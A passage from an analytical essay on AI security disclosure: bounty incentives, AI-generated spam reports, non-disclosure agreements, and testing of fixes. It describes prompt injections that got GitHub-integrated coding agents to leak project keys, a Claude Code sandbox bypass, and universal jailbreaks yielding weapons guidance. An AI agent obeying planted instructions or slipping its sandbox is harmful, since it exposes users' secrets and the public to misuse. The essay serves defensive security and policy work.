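The argument so far depends on researchers responding to money, which isn't obvious when many of them look for flaws as a hobby. Google provided a fairly good test in July 2024, when it raised the maximum reward in its main programme from $31,337 to $101,010 but left rewards for its least important services almost unchanged. Before that, the rewards had hardly changed since 2013.

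Wang and colleagues, all affiliated with Google, studied 957 confirmed vulnerabilities from 487 researchers, covering the 18 months before the change and the six months after it. For comparison, they used two other Google programmes that kept their old rewards. They ended the study period at the end of 2024 because AI tools and higher rewards at other companies would have made later figures harder to interpret.

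They measured the response as an elasticity, the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the average reward paid. An elasticity of 0.2 means that doubling the reward brings in about 20% more bugs.

| Type of bug | Per month before | Per month after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
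| Exceptional reports ("high merit") | 1.5 | 4.7 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| Most sensitive services ("Tier 0") | 0.3 | 3.3 | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

The overall response was weak. Google's average payment rose by 177%, but the number of bugs rose by only 37%, and that increase may have had other causes. Wang and colleagues also used regression discontinuity, which compares the trends just before and just after the change. They estimated an increase of ten bugs a month, with an interval from −8 to 28, so they could not establish that the higher rewards increased the total. When they left out Google's cloud products, which got their own programme that October, the overall increase disappeared.

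The rise in Tier 0 bugs is much more striking and remains after that check, but it is based on very few cases. The published averages imply about six such bugs in the 18 months before the change and 20 in the six months after, which is why the interval is so wide. Google also added the Tier 0 heading to its public table when it introduced the new rewards. If reviewers became more willing to use the label, some of the increase would come from relabelling.

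Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers responded much more strongly with high-value bugs, but this depends on how value is defined. It is true for bugs in sensitive services and probably for exceptional reports. But bugs that reviewers rated high or critical in severity had an elasticity barely above the overall figure.

The multitask prediction seems to hold within bug hunting. The share of bugs found in Google's ordinary services ("Tier 2") fell from about 29% before the change to 14% after it. Rewards for these bugs also rose, but by less, so researchers appear to have moved towards the best-paid targets. Google may be happy with that, since middling bugs take up reviewers' time too.

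The number of new researchers joining each month stayed about the same, but a small group of the newcomers were unusually productive, and veterans found more of the top bugs than before. Wang and colleagues suggest that professionals treat bounties as income and go where the pay is better, while incidental researchers come across a flaw when using a product and report it for whatever reward is offered. An earlier study of HackerOne, which Oyama and colleagues cite, also found that researchers responded little to higher rewards.

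The number of exceptional reports, the result most relevant to repair, tripled. Wang and colleagues say that engineers often find such reports easier to turn into changes. This is decent evidence that a programme can buy reports that are more useful for fixing flaws. But Wang and colleagues counted bugs rather than repairs, and nearly all of their study concerns ordinary software, so we can only guess whether people who write jailbreaks would respond in the same way.

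### When reports cost almost nothing to write

Rewards of this kind assume that finding a bug takes effort. In Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports*, Michael Daniel, head of the industry group Cyber Threat Alliance, says bounties paid hunters for their time and skill. AI tools have undermined that arrangement by making scanning quick and easy, he says, though an expert still has to check the results.

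The clearest case is curl, a free program for transferring data over networks. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, says the number of reports was fairly stable for years, then doubled in 2025, while the share that turned out to be real vulnerabilities fell from more than 15% to less than 5%. At those rates, 100 reports would once have contained 15 real flaws and 200 would now contain ten, so his volunteers were reading twice as many reports to find fewer flaws. Each report also took longer to dismiss, because machine-written ones are long, detailed and plausible. When Stenberg asked a question, some reporters pasted it into their AI tool and sent back the answer.

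Early in 2026 the project received seven reports within 16 hours, and none described a vulnerability. Stenberg ended the bounty that January to remove the incentive to submit poorly researched reports, whether or not AI had written them. He also moved reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, and told Computer Weekly that the switch had "an immense impact" on the number of reports. Because he made both changes together, it is hard to tell how much of that impact came from ending the bounty.

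HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins replies that curl is unusual, because open-source projects have small teams and little help with sorting reports. That is a fair point, since a company with paid reviewers can handle a number of reports that would overwhelm a group of volunteers.

Daniel advises lowering the reward, as one would expect a price to fall when supply rises. The Google results suggest that this would drive away professionals, who respond to the size of the reward and find most of the serious flaws. Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first bounties, says that any payment can be enough for someone using cheap AI labour. A programme that halved its top reward could therefore lose its experts while still receiving spam. Stenberg saw the bounty as a way to attract full-time hunters and gave it up reluctantly.

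Other organisers still pay rewards but have made it harder to submit a report. Oyama and colleagues list several examples. The bounty platform Immunefi limits new researchers to one report a day until they have earned a reward. Another platform, Cantina, takes a deposit with each submission and keeps it if the report is spam. Bugcrowd introduced permanent bans for mass submission in March 2026, after its queue grew by 334% in three weeks. The Node.js software project refuses reports from newcomers with no track record on HackerOne.

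In May 2026, the code-hosting company GitHub began to require a working demonstration of every bug and became stricter about scope. By July it had split its bug bounty programme into a public scheme and a private one, according to Hale (2026) in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*.

Do such barriers help the companies they protect? Oyama and colleagues built a mathematical model to find out. Researchers and attackers race to find the same severe bugs. A barrier costs researchers time or money but costs attackers nothing, because attackers never file reports. Some researchers leave, and the rest face less competition for rewards, until taking part is just worth the trouble again:

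expected payoff from searching = cost of getting past the barrier

When fewer researchers take part, attackers find more bugs first and the company suffers more breaches, but it also has fewer reports to triage. Whether its total costs rise or fall depends on the cost of triage. In the main numerical example, a stricter barrier cuts the pool from about 26 experts to 9. This raises the company's total costs by 9% if triage is free and lowers them by 16% at the highest triage cost in the example. Companies with the most to lose from a breach are the most likely to be worse off.

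The company may not notice the damage, because each remaining researcher wins more often, so figures such as the average reward per researcher improve while fewer bugs get caught. Oyama and colleagues offer a check that uses the company's own records. The barrier has certainly helped if the company saves more on triage and bounties than the cost of a breach multiplied by the fall in valid severe reports.

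All the numbers in the example are illustrative. More seriously, the model contains no junk reports, as Oyama and colleagues acknowledge, so it omits the main benefit of an anti-spam rule and cannot show whether such rules do more harm than good. It also assumes that one discovery closes the bug to everybody else, which is reasonable for software with a patch. But if the developer can't fully fix a jailbreak, attackers can keep using it after someone reports it, so losing a few researchers would reduce protection by less than the model implies.

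A filter that removed only invalid reports would avoid the trade-off. In *From Reviewers' Lens*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could provide one. They collected 9,942 public reports from HackerOne, 1,400 of them invalid, and asked models to classify each as valid or invalid. GPT-5 was right 82% of the time, compared with 86% for simply accepting every report, and it caught only 28% of the invalid ones.

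The team then gave GPT-5 similar past reports, along with reviewers' reasons for rejecting the bad ones. For information disclosure, the most common type of flaw in the sample, the share of invalid reports it caught rose from 29% to 86%. Even so, about four in ten of the reports it rejected were valid. A researcher whose valid report is rejected has good reason to stop submitting, so a developer would want a person to check the rejections, which uses up some of the time the filter saved.

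### Payment in reputation

Besides money, researchers on HackerOne earn a public reputation score. According to Zheng and colleagues, a reporter gains seven points when a company marks the report as resolved, gets nothing if it was informative, and loses five if it did not apply or ten if it was spam. Zheng and colleagues treat a resolved report as a flaw that the company has fixed. On that reading, the points depend more on the repair than most cash rewards do, although the researcher has little say in whether the repair happens. The score also penalises bad reports, which cash rewards can't do unless the platform takes a deposit.

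A good reputation may bring lenient treatment as well. Zheng and colleagues found 259 pairs of very similar reports with different outcomes. In 60% of them, the reporter with the higher reputation got the better outcome. The opposite happened in 25%, and in the rest the two reporters had equal reputation scores. Among reports rejected by a model they had trained, human reviewers had accepted 59% of those from reporters with a high reputation and 31% of those from reporters with a low one.

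This is weaker evidence of favouritism than it appears. Researchers build reputation by having reports accepted, so reputation and acceptance would be correlated even if reviewers never looked at the name. Experienced reporters may also include better evidence in videos and screenshots, which the model had no access to. And one of the team's examples compares reports sent to two different companies, one of which saw no sensitive action that an attacker could trigger. But if reviewers do favour familiar names, a loyalty bonus would reward the same people a second time for their reputation.

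Gray Swan also lets participants build a reputation. The best performer on its original platform was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at using conversation to get models to break their rules. Attacks on agents now take more technical skill, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are able and willing to do the work. The company has added beginners' challenges, training certificates and a way for top performers to join real testing projects. Newcomers can build a career this way, but mostly by getting good at attacks.

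Academic researchers have a similar reason to prefer attacks. In *Do Not Write That Jailbreak Paper* (2025), the security researcher Javier Rando argues that jailbreaking has become a benchmark competition, in which papers keep reporting higher success rates against models that everyone already knows how to break. He would rather see work that uncovers new kinds of vulnerability or improves our understanding of them. His complaint fits the multitask model. An attack paper's result is easy to measure and hard to dispute, because the model either gave the forbidden answer or it didn't. Researchers who propose a defence have to claim that the model won't give such an answer, and a single counterexample can prove them wrong a month later.

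Defenders of attack papers reply that such embarrassment is useful. In the best-known example, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine image-recognition defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted (*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, 2018). Seven relied on an effect that only made attacks harder to compute, and the team broke six of those completely and one partially. Without an incentive to publish attacks, people might have gone on relying on defences that did not work.

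Both sides can be right because they have different papers in mind. Another jailbreak of a model with known weaknesses adds little, while an attack on a defence that somebody is about to rely on can prevent a serious mistake. Conference reviewers could favour attacks of the second kind by asking what claim the attack refutes. They could also be stricter with defence papers, since an author who tests her own defence against weak attacks gets published whether or not the defence works.

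The non-disclosure agreement in OpenAI's biology programme rules out publication as a reward, so an academic has to choose between the prize and a paper before she starts. If she chooses the prize and wins, OpenAI's engineers learn how their safeguards failed, but she can't tell people building similar safeguards elsewhere.

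## Deciding who is told, and when

When the winner of OpenAI's biology prize signs the non-disclosure agreement, she gives up both the chance to publish a paper and a way to press OpenAI to fix the flaw. In ordinary software security, a researcher's freedom to publish pushes a vendor to repair a flaw it would rather leave alone. If she gives up that freedom, or can't safely use it, the developer can take as long as it likes to make the repair.

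### How a deadline gets software fixed

Suppose a researcher finds that the email company's website lets anyone reset a stranger's password. If she publishes at once, attackers can use the flaw before the company repairs it. If she tells only the company and promises to keep quiet, its engineers may spend the next year on new features instead. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which she reports the flaw privately, then publishes after a fixed period, often 90 days, whether or not the company has acted.

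The deadline gives the company a reason to fix the flaw promptly. Publication makes the company look competent if its engineers repair the page within a month, but if they do nothing, customers, journalists and attackers all learn about the flaw on day 90. For software that customers install themselves, the CVE matters too, because security tools can match it against the versions a business is running and warn staff to update.

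In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that researchers and vendors fought for years before settling on this arrangement. (Rich Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, an AI safety non-profit, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments.) They want a body for AI modelled on the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. Since 1988, the center has taken reports of software flaws, coordinated fixes among the affected vendors and published advisories, which are public warnings about a flaw and what to do about it.

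Anthropic uses Claude to look for flaws in open-source software, and it already sets deadlines for the maintainers, who have been getting 90 days. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the target in January 2027 to 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for another 14 days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days. Once a patch exists, Anthropic generally waits another 30 days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch.

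A deadline doesn't add engineers, though, so volunteers with a long queue of reports can't clear it just because a date is approaching. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about 12%. That share is a poor measure of how well deadlines work, because many of the reports may be recent and maintainers may patch a flaw without telling Anthropic.

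Anthropic is less strict when it receives the report. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, requires a researcher who finds a flaw in Anthropic's systems to keep it secret until the company gives her written notice. The company says it supports her right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing, but it sets no date after which she may publish without its agreement. The policy covers ordinary web and software flaws, which engineers can usually patch, so the difficulty of fixing models doesn't explain the missing date.

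### What goes wrong when the flaw is in a model

A disclosure deadline depends on everyone being able to tell when the vendor has fixed the flaw. If the email company blocks the researcher's sentence on day 10, it can announce a fix, but when she publishes on day 90, attackers will still learn an approach that works with new wording. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. A developer that fixes one of those jailbreaks before the deadline is still vulnerable to the others.

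How bad this is depends on how well developers can repair a whole class of attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. They dispute Google's view that such repairs take long efforts across many disciplines, because some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. If they are right, a period of secrecy gives a developer time to make a useful repair. The prospects look worse for prompt injection, for the reasons David C gave.

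Attacks also carry over from one developer's model to another's. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight services affected by one jailbreak and seven by another. Each jailbreak works with almost the same wording on every service listed for it. Attacks on agents carry over too. Willison notes in *The Summer of Johann* that a researcher took over the OpenHands agent with an attack he had already used on Anthropic's computer-using agent in October 2024. If a researcher publishes as soon as the first developer has a fix, attackers can use the method against the other developers, but waiting for all of them delays publication until the slowest has a fix.

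The developer of a hosted model can retrain it or add a filter overnight, and every user gets the change without installing anything. But the researcher who reported a flaw can't tell whether the developer fixed it or an unrelated change has temporarily hidden it. A CVE is also less useful to customers who have no version to update, though many AI products, including most coding agents, run partly on the customer's side and do have version numbers.

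Finally, publishing a flaw before a fix exists may do real damage. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to help them design explosives and plan attacks. A responsible researcher who has a working jailbreak for weapons questions won't publish it on day 90. The developer knows this, so the threat of publication puts little pressure on it to meet the deadline.

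### Who gains from silence

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Both attach non-disclosure agreements to the routes that pay. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Anthropic forbids participants to disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones) outside of the Program without express consent". Including resolved jailbreaks is hard to defend on safety grounds, since a general account of a jailbreak that no longer works gives attackers little help.

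Under these agreements, the developer still benefits from fixing a flaw because the fix takes a technique away from attackers. But it faces no public criticism for delay, because the outsider who knows about the flaw can't mention it. Other developers lose the most, since the agreements leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn them about a jailbreak that also works on their models. Katie Moussouris asks why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them", especially with no guarantee of payment. Some people evidently won't sign. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 biology bounty, one commenter on the technology forum Hacker News wrote that the subject closely matched their interests but that the agreement was a lot to ask.

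Anthropic also runs a more open channel, for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit without signing an agreement, publish after settling the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers, but the channel doesn't pay. A jailbreaker who reports to Anthropic can therefore be paid or be free to publish, depending on the subject, but not both.

Google has offered both since at least 2024, with the motto "we buy bugs, not silence". To earn a reward, a researcher must give reasonable notice and allow time for a repair. After that, Google doesn't try to control what she publishes, and it often comments on shared drafts. A quick fix lets her publish sooner, and Google has a reason to hurry because it can't prevent publication. But Google doesn't specify how long "reasonable" is, and its bounty excludes jailbreaks, so the policy doesn't help the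 people who find them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the channels that Google offers instead. The thumbs-down button in the product gave no acknowledgement and no way to describe a method, and the form for legal complaints carried a warning that Google might take no action.

A joint notice suits flaws that affect many developers. For the two jailbreaks, CERT told five developers on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, then published on 25 April. The first five had 50 days and X had 17. Nobody gains from delay, and smaller developers hear about attacks they might otherwise have missed. But the researchers received thanks and no money, and readers learn little from the notice about what happened next. CERT can set a publication date, but it can't make companies explain their response. It reports that various vendors made statements and altered their services, yet the only statement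 it prints is from DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, which called the finding a traditional jailbreak and promised to keep improving its protections. Six other developers are listed with their status "unknown" and no statement.

0DIN, a bounty programme started by the software organisation Mozilla, pays researchers for flaws in many developers' models and passes the reports to the developers. It also sells access to the reports during the waiting period before they become public, giving customers "hundreds of days of early access", according to 0DIN's *Public Disclosures*. At one count, 92 reports were public and 795 were for customers only. A business that builds on someone else's model can use these reports to test its own product, so the sale protects some people early. But a report is worth most to a subscriber while the jailbreak still works and few others know about it. If developers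 fixed every jailbreak within a week, early access would be worth very little and 0DIN would earn less, though there is no evidence that it slows any repair.

0DIN also replays its hidden catalogue against each new model. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 of its jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. Hall calls the last figure a minimum because 0DIN lost access to Fable 5 before finishing the test. These numbers come from a company that sells a scanning tool, and they don't show how well the models would resist uncatalogued attacks. Still, they suggest that Anthropic's safeguards against known attacks have improved considerably, and that old attacks can work on a new model from its first day.

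### Three reports about coding agents

Aonan Guan, who leads cloud and AI security at Wyze Labs, found a flaw that should have suited ordinary disclosure quite well. GitHub runs automatic jobs for the software projects it hosts, for example when a stranger reports a problem or proposes a change. Anthropic, Google and GitHub each offer an AI agent for these jobs. The agent reads what the stranger wrote, often in an environment that also holds the project's passwords and access keys. Guan showed that instructions planted in the stranger's text could get Anthropic's agent to reveal those keys. Researchers from Johns Hopkins University then helped him do the same to the other two agents.

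Guan reported the Anthropic flaw in October 2025. Lyons (2026) reports in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that Anthropic asked whether the technique could steal more sensitive data, and Guan showed that it could. In November the company raised the flaw's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid him $100. GitHub first closed his report as a known issue that its staff couldn't reproduce. After Guan sent more evidence, GitHub reopened the report and paid him in March 2026.

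| Agent | Reward | What the developer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | $100 | Blocked one command and added a warning to the documentation |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the agent's prompt |
| GitHub's Copilot Agent | $500 | Announced no specific change, but said it was exploring restrictions |

These sums come from Guan's own account, *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026). SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* gives the same figures, but The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* describes Google's payment as undisclosed. The payments total $1,937 for work by several people.

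The repairs were shallow. Anthropic blocked one command, and Guan says others can do the same thing, though he told SecurityWeek he hadn't attempted a full bypass of the fix. Google gave its agent new instructions but left it with the same tools. Guan recommends giving each agent only the tools and keys its job requires, but none of the three developers announced such a change.

Anthropic told Guan that the agent "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". In its documentation, the company now tells projects to use the agent only on contributions they trust. GitHub called the flaw a "previously identified architectural limitation" and said his report had sparked some great internal discussions. None of the three companies answered Lyons's questions.

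At the time of her article in April 2026, none of them had assigned a CVE or published an advisory either. Guan told her that some projects were certainly still using a vulnerable version and might never find out. Each project's maintainers control the version and settings of these agents, so the difficulty with hosted models doesn't excuse this. Even without a complete fix, the vendors could have used an advisory to tell maintainers to stop running the agent on strangers' contributions. Prompt injections can also receive CVEs, and Willison lists one from the year before for GitHub Copilot.

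In the companies' defence, the number of exposed projects may be small. By default, GitHub withholds a project's keys from jobs that strangers trigger by proposing changes from their own copy of the code. Guan says projects with looser settings exist, but he gives no count.

A second dispute had even less to do with AI in particular. Guan found a way through Claude Code's sandbox, a barrier that should let the agent contact only the internet addresses its user has approved. The cause was an ordinary programming error. Anthropic told SecurityWeek (*Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*) that its own staff had found the error first and shipped a fix on 31 March 2026. Guan's report arrived on 3 April, so Anthropic closed it as a duplicate.

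Lyons (2026) reports in *Even Claude agrees* that Guan accepts that timeline. He objects that Claude Code's users got no CVE, advisory or release note, and so had no way to learn that the barrier had been open for more than five months. Anthropic answered that anyone can view the public code change. That is true, but hardly anyone who uses a coding tool reads every change to the libraries it depends on. An earlier hole in the same sandbox did get a CVE, but Anthropic assigned it to one of those libraries and refused Guan's request for one that named Claude Code.

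Guan thinks it reasonable for vendors to differ over CVEs, but says that "the advisory is a must". The sandbox case supports him, because Anthropic had a complete fix and still didn't warn users. Staying silent spares a developer some embarrassment and customer complaints. The bounties didn't stop Guan from publishing both flaws himself, which is how the public learned about them.

The underlying weakness remained after his reports. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* describes research presented at the Black Hat security conference in 2026, in which the attack on Anthropic's agent again started from text a stranger had posted on GitHub. The attackers got the project's keys and could run their own code.

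### When a report reaches the government

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that an alleged jailbreak led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) broadly confirms this but describes a less direct shutdown. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version for selected partners with fewer safeguards. On 12 June the government put both models under export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

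Anthropic says that the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Hall instead attributes the action to a jailbreak published a few days earlier by Pliny the Liberator, a well-known hobbyist. Anthropic's account is better supported. Moussouris read the White House's report for an article in *The Atlantic*, which Willison (2026) quotes. She said that it involved IT experts asking Fable to help find and patch bugs, and described the result as "the model working as intended". Anthropic had sent her the report, but she said that the company wasn't paying her.

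Anthropic benefits from calling the flaw minor. It says every model it tested, including much less capable ones, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still fixed the flaw in less than three weeks by training a new classifier. According to the company's own figures, the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests. Guan's finding, which Anthropic scored at 9.4 out of 10, led to one blocked command and a warning.

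The two flaws are too different for a strict comparison, but commercial pressure probably explains part of the gap. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think such outside pressure, rather than the severity of the two risks, also explains why Anthropic opened its channel for cyber jailbreaks without a non-disclosure agreement while keeping one for biology. This pressure could also backfire, because a developer that has seen one report take a flagship product off the market has a strong reason to keep the next one from officials.

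An agreed scale of severity would make such overreactions less likely. Anthropic has drafted one for cyber jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Reviewers score four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to use
- how easily an attacker could obtain it

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers can raise but not lower. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets zero, whatever its other scores. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software, would have scored high in December 2021, when no other tool could find it. It would score zero today because every scanner can find the flaw. Going by Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the finding in that report would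 presumably score close to zero as well. But if the developer does the scoring, outsiders still have to trust its judgement of what attackers could already do.

### Legal protection and a shared form

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes a broader reform: standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that accept a wide range of AI flaws and give researchers a legal safe harbour, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected.

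The safe harbour matters because testing a safeguard usually means breaking the developer's rules. To find out whether a chatbot will explain how to make a poison, a researcher has to ask it, and the developer could close her account or take her to court. Anthropic promises in its disclosure policy not to take legal action over good-faith research, and to acknowledge a report within three working days. But the policy excludes adversarial testing of models, and it's unclear whether the legal promise covers the jailbreak reports that Anthropic accepts by email. Anthropic also decides whether the research was in good faith. A wider promise would probably bring in more reports, since it would remove a risk that no reward fully covers, but it wouldn't oblige the developer to act on them.

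The proposal for shared reporting has become a working tool. In *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The systems were hard to find and inconsistent. Nine allowed public disclosure and eight shared reports with other organisations, but only three accepted anonymous reports. One of OpenAI's forms had seven fields, while the form from MITRE, a US research organisation, had 53. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

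In the consultation, researchers wanted a short form, while the people who receive reports wanted enough detail to act on. A developer may need to know which version of a model produced the answer, whether the user reached it through a website or another company's product, and in which country, but most forms collect only the model's name. FLARE-AI has six required fields and adds questions based on earlier answers, up to 30 in all. The researcher can download the finished report and send it herself, or have the tool send it to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once. FLARE-AI also gives guidance on sexual images of children, which only one of the 12 existing systems did. A researcher may commit a crime by keeping such images as evidence.

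If our researcher's delivery notice works on four companies' assistants, she could send one form to CERT instead of filling in four. That removes an obstacle to reporting, and no single developer can then ignore the report unnoticed. But sending the form to CERT doesn't make a company answer, as the joint notice on the two jailbreaks showed.

### A clearing house for jailbreaks

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that developers may prefer not to respond because legal scholars have warned that a written record of a known risk could help prove negligence in court. That motive is plausible, but an overworked safety team might also fail to reply.

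One proposal is for an independent body to take reports all year, judge their severity by published standards, and tell every affected developer and the relevant government agencies at the same time. The body would set a limited period of secrecy, help developers share fixes, and then help the researcher publish. Developers would pay for the rewards. Each report would also leave a dated record outside the developer's control, so a developer could no longer keep a report hidden by ignoring it.

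In the meantime, they ask developers to narrow their non-disclosure agreements. The agreements would still cover harmful answers and full prompts, but researchers could tell governments and other affected developers, and describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. This would partly restore the threat of publication, which AI deadlines lack because a researcher can't responsibly post a working prompt for weapons questions. She could instead announce that she reported a severe jailbreak 90 days ago and that it still works. The announcement would embarrass the developer and give an attacker little beyond the knowledge that a jailbreak exists.

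The plan has drawbacks. A body that collected working jailbreaks for every major model would be an attractive target for thieves, and it might hesitate to criticise developers if it depended on them for its rewards. It would also need their cooperation, because only developers can change their models. They may have more reason to cooperate after the Fable 5 episode, when an independent judgement of severity in the first few days could have spared Anthropic a long suspension.

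### The case against reporting every injection privately

Most of these proposals start with a private report. mbgsec's *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* argues against this step because nobody can fix prompt injection, and calling it fixed after blocking one prompt gives customers false confidence. Security staff publish each new computer virus's fingerprint for everyone to use rather than reporting the virus privately to Microsoft, because viruses are an inherent risk of computers that run any program. On this view, researchers should share injections in the same way and keep private disclosure for mistakes in an agent's design that a vendor can correct.

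Guan's case supports much of this. He reported a design problem, and two of the companies made changes without altering the design, while their customers heard nothing for months. The comparison with viruses is weaker, because a fingerprint identifies only exact copies of a file. A public list of prompts would fail in the same way, as a private blocklist does. The better argument for publication is that a vivid demonstration helps customers decide how much power to give an agent.

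That argument doesn't extend to jailbreaks that help people build weapons, because readers can't stop a stranger from using one. Someone who reads about an injection can cut her own agent's permissions the same afternoon. The timing of disclosure should therefore depend on whether readers can protect themselves before the developer finishes its repair. The projects that used Anthropic's agent could have protected themselves in November 2025, when the company paid Guan, by no longer running the agent on strangers' contributions. Without an advisory, most of them had no way to know they should until he published in April.

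## Testing whether a fix works and keeps working

Suppose the email company announces a fix before the disclosure deadline, and the assistant no longer forwards an invoice when it reads the researcher's delivery notice. The engineers may have dealt with the weakness, or they may just have added her sentence to a blocklist. The company can find out by running five tests, each of which catches failures that the earlier ones miss:

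1. Replay the reported attack.
2. Try variants that the engineers didn't see while they were building the fix.
3. Have a fresh team attack the system, with a description of the fix and a stated budget.
4. Measure how many harmless requests the system now refuses.
5. Repeat the other four tests after every update to the model.

### Replaying the reported attack

A replay catches fixes that never worked. In *x.js*, Afonso, Madeira Pereira and colleagues (2026) obtained working exploits for more than 1,600 published flaws in packages for Node.js, a system that runs JavaScript on servers. Where a patched version existed, they ran the exploit against that too. Of the 906 patched versions they could install, 94 failed to stop the exploit.

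Some of these failures may have a cause other than a faulty fix, such as an advisory that names the wrong version, so the team tried the same exploits on the latest release of each package. Two packages were still exploitable, one with more than 980,000 weekly downloads and the other with more than 500,000. Users who had followed the advisory and upgraded were still exposed and had no reason to suspect it.

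Replaying an attack once is usually enough to test a fix in ordinary software, but a model's answers vary. If the delivery notice attack worked half the time before the fix, a single replay would fail half the time even if the engineers had changed nothing. The tester should therefore replay the attack several times, and she needs to know how often it worked before the fix to judge how many replays are enough.

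### Variants that the engineers haven't seen

If an attack no longer works when the tester replays it, the engineers may have repaired the weakness or only blocked that particular wording. To find out which, the tester needs to try variants, such as the notice in Portuguese, a request for a contract instead of an invoice, or the same instruction in a calendar invitation. She also has to keep some variants from the engineers, who could otherwise build a filter that catches her variants and little else. Meta's claim to detect 100 variations of the Muse attack is much stronger evidence of a repair if its engineers didn't use those variations to build the classifiers.

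The best measurement of this problem comes from ordinary software. *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) tested two AI agents on 101 known flaws in C, C++ and Java programs. One agent wrote an exploit, the other changed the program until that exploit failed, and the first then attacked the changed program. In 41 of the 101 runs, the repair blocked the original exploit but the attacking agent found another way to exploit the same flaw, so a developer who only replayed the original exploit would have accepted the repair.

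The 41% figure is an upper bound, because the team didn't automatically check that each new exploit wasn't a disguised copy of an old one. AI agents also wrote all the repairs, and a good human engineer might have done better. But human engineers leave gaps too. For 40 of the 101 flaws, the team wrote attacks that still worked after the official fix. In 2016, for example, the maintainers of the Java library plexus-utils added a check to stop archives from writing files outside a chosen folder. The check also accepted neighbouring folders whose names began the same way, and the maintainers didn't correct it for more than nine years.

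Iranmanesh and colleagues tested the final repairs with attacks that neither agent had seen. When an agent worked only from a description of the flaw, its repairs blocked an average of 78% of the attacks that the official fix stops. The average rose to 85% when the other agent kept attacking and the repairs had to withstand each new exploit. For attacks that the official fix misses, it rose from 42% to 63%. The extra rounds raised the average cost from $0.45 to $2.09 per flaw, which is very little for most companies. The repairs still let many attacks through, so a developer needs separate tests at the end.

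Most of the improvement came from the repeated attacks, and giving the repairing agent a working exploit at the start helped only a little. For one flaw, the exploit made the repair worse because the agent focused on the route the exploit used and neglected others it had covered when working from the description. This is only one case, but OpenAI's bonus for reliable demonstrations could narrow what engineers fix in the same way.

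The team's scoring rule is worth copying. Every test run ends as reproduced, blocked or inconclusive, and a repair gets no credit for inconclusive runs. For example, if the email company's test server crashes, the invoice stays where it is, but not because of the fix, so the run is inconclusive.

These methods apply to AI models better than the numbers do. The 41% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often attackers get past a fix to a chatbot, because a chatbot rarely has a clear boundary for a patch to enforce. It's also easier to tell whether a file has landed in the wrong folder than whether an answer about chemistry is dangerous, so jailbreak tests need graders with clear rules.

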